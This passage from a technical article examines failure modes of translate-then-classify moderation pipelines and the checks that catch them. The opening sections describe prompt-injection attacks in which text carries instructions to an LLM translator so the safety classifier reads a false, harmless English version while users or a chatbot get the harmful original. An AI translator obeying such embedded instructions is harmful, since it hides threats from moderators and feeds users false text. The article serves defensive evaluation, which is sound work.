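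The calculation leaves out that the chatbot also receives the instruction meant for the translator. If the chatbot follows that instruction too, the harmful request may go unanswered. The user needs a message that misleads the translator but still has the chatbot respond to the original request. This is plausible when a company uses a small, cheap translator and a much stronger chatbot. The chatbot may also refuse the request, although the tests of romanized prompts showed that small chatbots often fail to refuse harmful requests in unusual forms.

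On a social network, the attacker doesn't need a chatbot. The classifier checks the false translation, while other users read the original threat. They would also see the odd instruction beside it, but that wouldn't make the threat less frightening. If the service shows moderators only the English version of reported posts, they would find nothing to remove.

An attacker who is also the chatbot's user gains little if the chatbot, like the classifier, works from the translation. Replacing a harmful request with small talk would fool the classifier, but the chatbot would then answer only the small talk. The user could make the translator produce a different request in English, but the classifier would check that request too, and the user could have typed it in English anyway.

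A translator that obeys the text can still harm someone other than the text's author. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize an Arabic web page that contains an instruction to the translator. The page's author can use that instruction to change the English version, and the chatbot will summarize a false text. The classifier would have nothing to flag if the false text was harmless in tone. If the chatbot received the original page instead, the classifier could clear a translation that left out the page's harmful content, including any instructions aimed at the chatbot.

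Google has already found web pages with instructions for AI systems in an archive of the public web. The number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were unsophisticated. The scan did not cover the major social networks, and the results are not specific to translators.

Translating the chatbot's answer back into the user's language is another weak point if no safety check follows. An answer that quotes a web page or the user's own message could carry an injected instruction to the translator, which could then output something the chatbot never produced. The screenshots of drug and malware instructions suggest that a translator can supply harmful content by itself. Google Translate resisted injection when translating out of English in the February test, but the general LLMs of 2024 often did not. Nobody seems to have measured this risk in a working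 pipeline.

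## What the cases share, and which checks catch which failure

A pivot pipeline is most at risk when a mistranslation reads well. The English classifier scores only the translation, so it can't detect that the original meant something different. For example, "Sala is a rich man" looks like a harmless remark and "hurt them" like a threat.

| Failure | What the classifier receives | Visible in the English? | Usual result | Worst affected | Needs an attacker? | Most useful check |
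|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | Fluent, milder English | No | Misses | Slang, codes and dialects in any language | No, though codes are often deliberate | Classifying the original too |
| Added toxicity | Fluent English with an insult or threat | No | False alarms | Dialects and names of communities | No | Comparing with the source or a second translation |
| Pass-through | Words in another language | Yes | Mostly misses | Romanized and mixed text | No | Word-level language identification |
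| Translation refusal | An apology or an empty string | Usually | Misses | Openly harmful text and accounts of harm | No | Refusal detection |
| Prompt injection | Text that the attacker influenced | Often not | Misses | No consistent pattern | Yes | A second translator that takes no instructions |

The amount of data for a language is only a rough guide to the risk. GPT-3.5 lost 21 points of recall in Italian, X-Guard did worse in French than in Khmer, and every model tested on indirect suicidal messages did worst when Urdu was mixed with English. A builder who checks only the languages with little data will miss some of the worst failures.

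### Cheap checks on the output

Simple programs can find refusals, copied text and runaway output. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* translated long web pages and checked every output for an empty result or refusal phrase, endless repetition, too little text, and an ending in mid-sentence. It retried failed pages in smaller pieces and used another model when the provider's policy blocked the first one. Two language models then judged that between 97.3% and 99.7% of the translated pages kept the harmful subject, action and detail. The study had no comparison without the checks, so it doesn't show how much they helped, but they require little computation.

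Refusal detectors are less reliable in some languages than others, as the Levantine Arabic results in *Translate, then Detect* showed. A live pipeline should probably use a lower threshold than the Meta team did, because a false detection causes one extra translation, while a missed refusal can let a threat through.

Language identification on the output can catch a message that the translator copied whole. But an identifier that mislabelled romanized Urdu as English before translation will probably do so again afterwards. It will also label a sentence English when only one word is left untranslated, even if that word is a slur. Labelling each word separately helps catch these leftover words. A program can also count the words that appear in both the message and its translation. Names and borrowed English words will match too, so a high count is a reason to try another translator, not to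 block the message.

Length limits catch other faults, such as X-Guard's runaway translations. Each language needs its own limit because Chinese, for example, uses far fewer characters than English for the same content. In a long message, one missing sentence may not change the length enough to stand out, so counting sentences works better. Neither method can detect a mistranslated word, such as "close the shop" in place of "burn the shop".

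### Why a good quality score can hide a lost threat

Quality estimation compares the translation with the source, so in principle it can detect fluent errors. But a single score for the whole sentence tends to reflect how much of the sentence is right, so an error of one or two words may barely lower it.

Suppose a scorer rates a translation by the fraction of its words that are right. A 20-word translation of a threat scores 0.95 if its only error is "close" in place of "burn". A clumsy translation of the same length with four slightly wrong words, none of them important, scores 0.80. A pipeline that holds back anything below 0.85 would stop the clumsy translation and pass the one that lost the threat. Real scorers are more sophisticated, but many learn from people's ratings of whole sentences, which can have a similar effect.

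*Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) tested standard metrics on Arabic tweets about mental health whose translations all contained a critical error. BERTScore averaged 0.91 out of 1, but it tends to be high for most fluent text, so the differences between types of error are more informative. Translations with small changes, such as a dropped phrase or a lost "not", scored highest on most metrics. The metrics also compared each translation with a correct one, which a live pipeline never has.

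Scoring translations without a reference doesn't solve the problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in manuals for farm machinery, cites a test in which a strong quality estimation model failed to detect when negations were removed or words were replaced by their opposites. GPT-4 also gave misleadingly high scores to its own translations of the Korean suicide posts.

The clearest measurement comes from the critical error detection task in the 2022 WMT competition. *CometKiwi* (2022) defines critical errors as large departures from the source's meaning that could do harm. It says one way to enter the task was to use a general quality score with no training on critical errors. In the English-German development data, 951 of 17,280 translations (5.5%) had a critical error. The baseline systems flagged the 5.5% of translations that they scored as worst.

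| Baseline | Critical errors found | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 52 of 951 | 0 |
| General quality score | 149 of 951 | 0.11 |
| Detector trained for the task | 856 of 951 | 0.89 |

The counts follow from the recall figures that WMT published. The Matthews correlation measures how well flags match real errors, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When a system flags exactly as many translations as there are errors, it simplifies to:

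Matthews correlation = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here *p* is the share of flags that are correct and *b* is the share of translations with an error. For the general score, the result is (0.157 − 0.055) / 0.945 = 0.11. Flagging by this score caught about three times as many errors as random flagging but missed 84% of all errors. In English-Portuguese, the score's correlation was only 0.07.

Quality estimation is more useful for choosing languages than for checking individual messages. In the Meta comparison, translation helped toxicity detection more in languages with higher average quality scores, even though the scores came from a separate set of texts. A builder could use such scores to decide which languages to try translation on first.

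### Detectors trained to find critical errors

A detector trained for the task seems far better, but its success depends on which errors it is tested on. *INVAR-Agri* reports that the best English-German system in the 2021 WMT task reached a correlation of only 0.55. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested language models on data from both years, and this table gives the correlations for three of the models.

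| Model | 2021 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini, no training | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Chopra and colleagues explain that the 2021 errors involve subtler changes of meaning. The fine-tuned models also trained on 155,511 examples from the 2022 collection and only 8,000 from the 2021 one. A high score on familiar errors therefore doesn't show that a detector will notice a new slang term. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

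The test errors also differ from those in safety pipelines. According to *Lost in the Source Language* (2024), the 2022 data contains additions, omissions and errors in names, numbers and negation. That study removed the omissions, the type closest to a dropped slur, before testing older models. In some settings, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B missed more than a quarter of the remaining errors, and they marked many correct passages as wrong. All these tests also translated out of English, whereas a pivot translates into English.

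A published classification of critical errors includes changes in toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that this category covers both harm that a translator removes and harm it adds, although their study measured only additions. A safety team could train a detector for both by replacing the threat or slur in correct translations of abusive messages with something milder, and by adding threats or slurs to correct translations of harmless messages. *INVAR-Agri* cites evidence that training labels made automatically from existing translations can be about as good as human labels for quality estimation. It also describes xCOMET, a model that marks each error and rates how serious it is. A pipeline could use these ratings to hold a message for one serious error, regardless of the average score.

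In the earlier example of a thousand harmful messages among a million harmless ones, the pipeline missed 122 harmful messages because translation had removed or weakened the harm. A detector as accurate as the trained WMT baseline would find 90% of those, about 110, raising recall from 76% to 87%. The baseline also flagged about 0.6% of correct translations, so the detector would hold back roughly 5,800 harmless messages, plus any harmless ones with a real translation error. This would be worthwhile if the detector worked as well on slang translated into English, but the WMT results don't show that it would.

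### Translating twice

Back-translation translates the English back into the original language and compares the result with what the user wrote. It should expose many injected or invented sentences, because the returned text would have little in common with the message. It is a poor check for pass-through, since text that was copied once may be copied again and match perfectly. It could also miss some softened slurs. The slur in the Sala post, for example, looks so much like the Italian for "rich" that a comparison based on letters might treat the returned sentence as nearly identical. Harmless paraphrases would lower the similarity score. Neither X-Guard nor the Meta comparison tested back-translation as a check, so its value in a pivot pipeline is uncertain.

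Comparing two independent translations into English avoids some of these problems. The best pair is probably an LLM translator and a dedicated translation model, because the dedicated model doesn't follow commands in the text or refuse to translate it. The pipeline can classify both translations and flag the message if either looks harmful.

Translating the same text with two translators often leads to different labels, as it did with Google's and NLLB's in the Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues. In the tool-use study, labels based on NLLB's and Microsoft's translations of Igbo and Swahili answers agreed 73% to 90% of the time. Both samples contained a lot of harmful material, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer disagreements. Labels that agree can both be wrong, because two translators trained on similar web text may both give a rare slang word its common meaning.

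### Classifying the original as well

A pipeline can also run a multilingual classifier on the original message and flag the message if either that classifier or the English one flags it. The multilingual classifier doesn't use the translation, so a softened translation can't affect its result.

In the running example, the pivot has 76% recall and a 2.88% false-alarm rate. Suppose the multilingual classifier has 70% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate, and that the two make their errors independently. Together they give:

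recall = 1 − (0.24 × 0.30) = 92.8%

false-alarm rate = 1 − (0.9712 × 0.97) = 5.8%

Recall rises by 17 points, but false alarms double. About one in 63 flagged messages would be harmful, compared with one in 39 with the pivot alone.

Adding a multilingual classifier helps to the extent that it catches harmful text the English pipeline misses. The two are unlikely to fail independently, since a new code word for a drug may be unfamiliar to both the translator and the multilingual classifier.

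| Pivot's misses that the multilingual classifier also misses | Combined recall |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 92.8% |
| 50% | 88.0% |
| 70% | 83.2% |
| 100% | 76.0% |

The pivot's 240 misses consist of 38 messages whose harm was still visible in English, 122 that lost some or all of it in translation, and 80 that were left untranslated or refused. If the multilingual classifier misses 80% of the first group, which are probably hard cases, and half of the other two, it misses 131 of the 240, and combined recall is roughly 87%. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that 93% is optimistic. If half of the pivot's false alarms also triggered the multilingual classifier, the combined false-alarm rate would be 4.4% instead of 5.8%.

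Multilingual classifiers are also less consistent than a single pair of figures can show. *SingGuard*, from June 2026, tested many of them on two sets of multilingual prompts, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from its reported accuracy, precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | PolyGuardPrompts, recall | PolyGuardPrompts, false alarms | RTP-LX, recall | RTP-LX, false alarms |
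|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 7 | 45 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75 | 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87 | 9 | 83 | 29 |
| Granite Guardian | 79 | 15 | 93 | 61 |
| SingGuard-8B | 89 | 10 | 86 | 19 |

Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which counts as unsafe in the strict setting and safe in the loose one. In the loose setting, its results on PolyGuardPrompts are close to the 70% and 3% in the example. On RTP-LX, its recall drops to 35%. Adding a classifier with that recall to the pivot would raise recall only to 84%, even if their errors were independent.

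The three classifiers with high recall on RTP-LX also flag 19% to 61% of its harmless prompts. Those prompts may be harder to classify than everyday messages, so the rates could be lower in use, but rates close to these would still be too high for a service. The rates are averages across languages and may be much higher for some of them.

A classifier can do better when it checks a chatbot's answer instead of the user's prompt. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the harmful prompts in RTP-LX but 93% of the harmful answers. A service that checks both has some protection when a harmful prompt passes the check in English translation, provided it checks the answer in the language the user will read.

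### How often the original and the translation get the same label

The tool-use study, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how much the two routes overlap. The table compares GPT-4o's labels for chatbots' original answers with its labels for NLLB's English translations. The last column comes from a different check, which compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels for original answers with GPT-4o's.

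| Language | Answers translated | Same label after translation | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe | Gemini and GPT-4o agree on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 72.4% | 31 | 14 | 80.1% |
| Swahili | 148 | 83.1% | 18 | 7 | 86.4% |
| Lao | 75 | 82.7% | 10 | 3 | 72.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7% | 3 | 1 | 84.9% |

Translation removed flags as well as adding them. GPT-4o labelled 76 of the Igbo answers harmful in the original, but did not label 14 of those (18%) harmful in English translation. A check that used both versions would flag 107 answers as harmful in at least one, compared with 76 from the originals alone and 93 from the translations alone. No native speaker labelled these answers, so some of the extra flags may be wrong.

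Changing the judge altered about as many labels as changing the language. The comparison is rough because the two checks used different samples, but it suggests that when an original and its translation get different labels, the cause isn't necessarily a translation error. The samples also left out answers that a language identifier had assigned to the wrong language. Messages like those are the most likely to pass through a pivot untranslated, so agreement in a real pipeline could be lower.

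### Testing the translation step alone

A good test starts with harmful and harmless messages written by native speakers in users' own spellings, scripts and dialects. The harmless messages should include some of the same charged words as the harmful ones, for example by quoting an insult or reporting a threat.

Messages translated from English are a poor substitute for messages originally written in other languages because they contain little native slang, and filtering them can hide translation errors. *SingGuard*'s developers rechecked their translated training examples and dropped those whose harmful intent had changed. That makes sense for training data, but in a test of a translator, it would remove the errors being counted.

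Each message also needs a careful human translation into English as a control. The same classifier, with the same threshold, then scores both the human and the machine translation. For harmful messages, comparing the results separates machine translation errors from classifier errors.

| Human translation | Machine translation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | The harm survived |
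| Flagged | Passed | The translator lost the harm |
| Passed | Passed | The classifier missed the harm, or it doesn't come across in English |
| Passed | Flagged | The translator made the message sound worse |

The share of messages flagged in human translation that are also flagged in machine translation is an estimate of how much harmful content survives machine translation. If a harmless message is flagged only in machine translation, that suggests the machine translation added toxicity. Human translators also soften text, as the volunteers in the Singlish study did, so a second native speaker should compare the human translation with the original.

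Small samples can easily miss rare but serious errors. If a translator removes the harm from 4% of harmful messages, a test needs about 75 such messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. Measuring the error rate with any precision takes several hundred harmful messages, and separate results for dialects or romanized text take more.

Refusals should stay in the results, along with what the pipeline did with each one. Otherwise, a "safe" label can cover very different outcomes. The tool-use study audited 200 non-harmful answers that small chatbots gave when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the chatbot blamed the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For a translator, the equivalent categories are accurate, softened, made harsher, left untranslated, refused, and changed by an instruction in the text.

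Native speakers should do this sorting where possible, because automatic auditors give different results. When the same study checked its Igbo translations of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 accepted 93.9%, GPT-4o accepted 86.5%, and Gemini, which applied a stricter standard, accepted 74.0%.

Prompt injection needs a separate test, which should report how often an attack succeeds on one attempt and after several.

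A builder should repeat the whole test whenever the translator changes, even to a newer model from the same company. The tool-use researchers retranslated their Hindi requests with a different OpenAI model, keeping the English originals, the four chatbots and the judge the same. The chatbots' average share of harmful answers fell from 65.2% to 59.9%.
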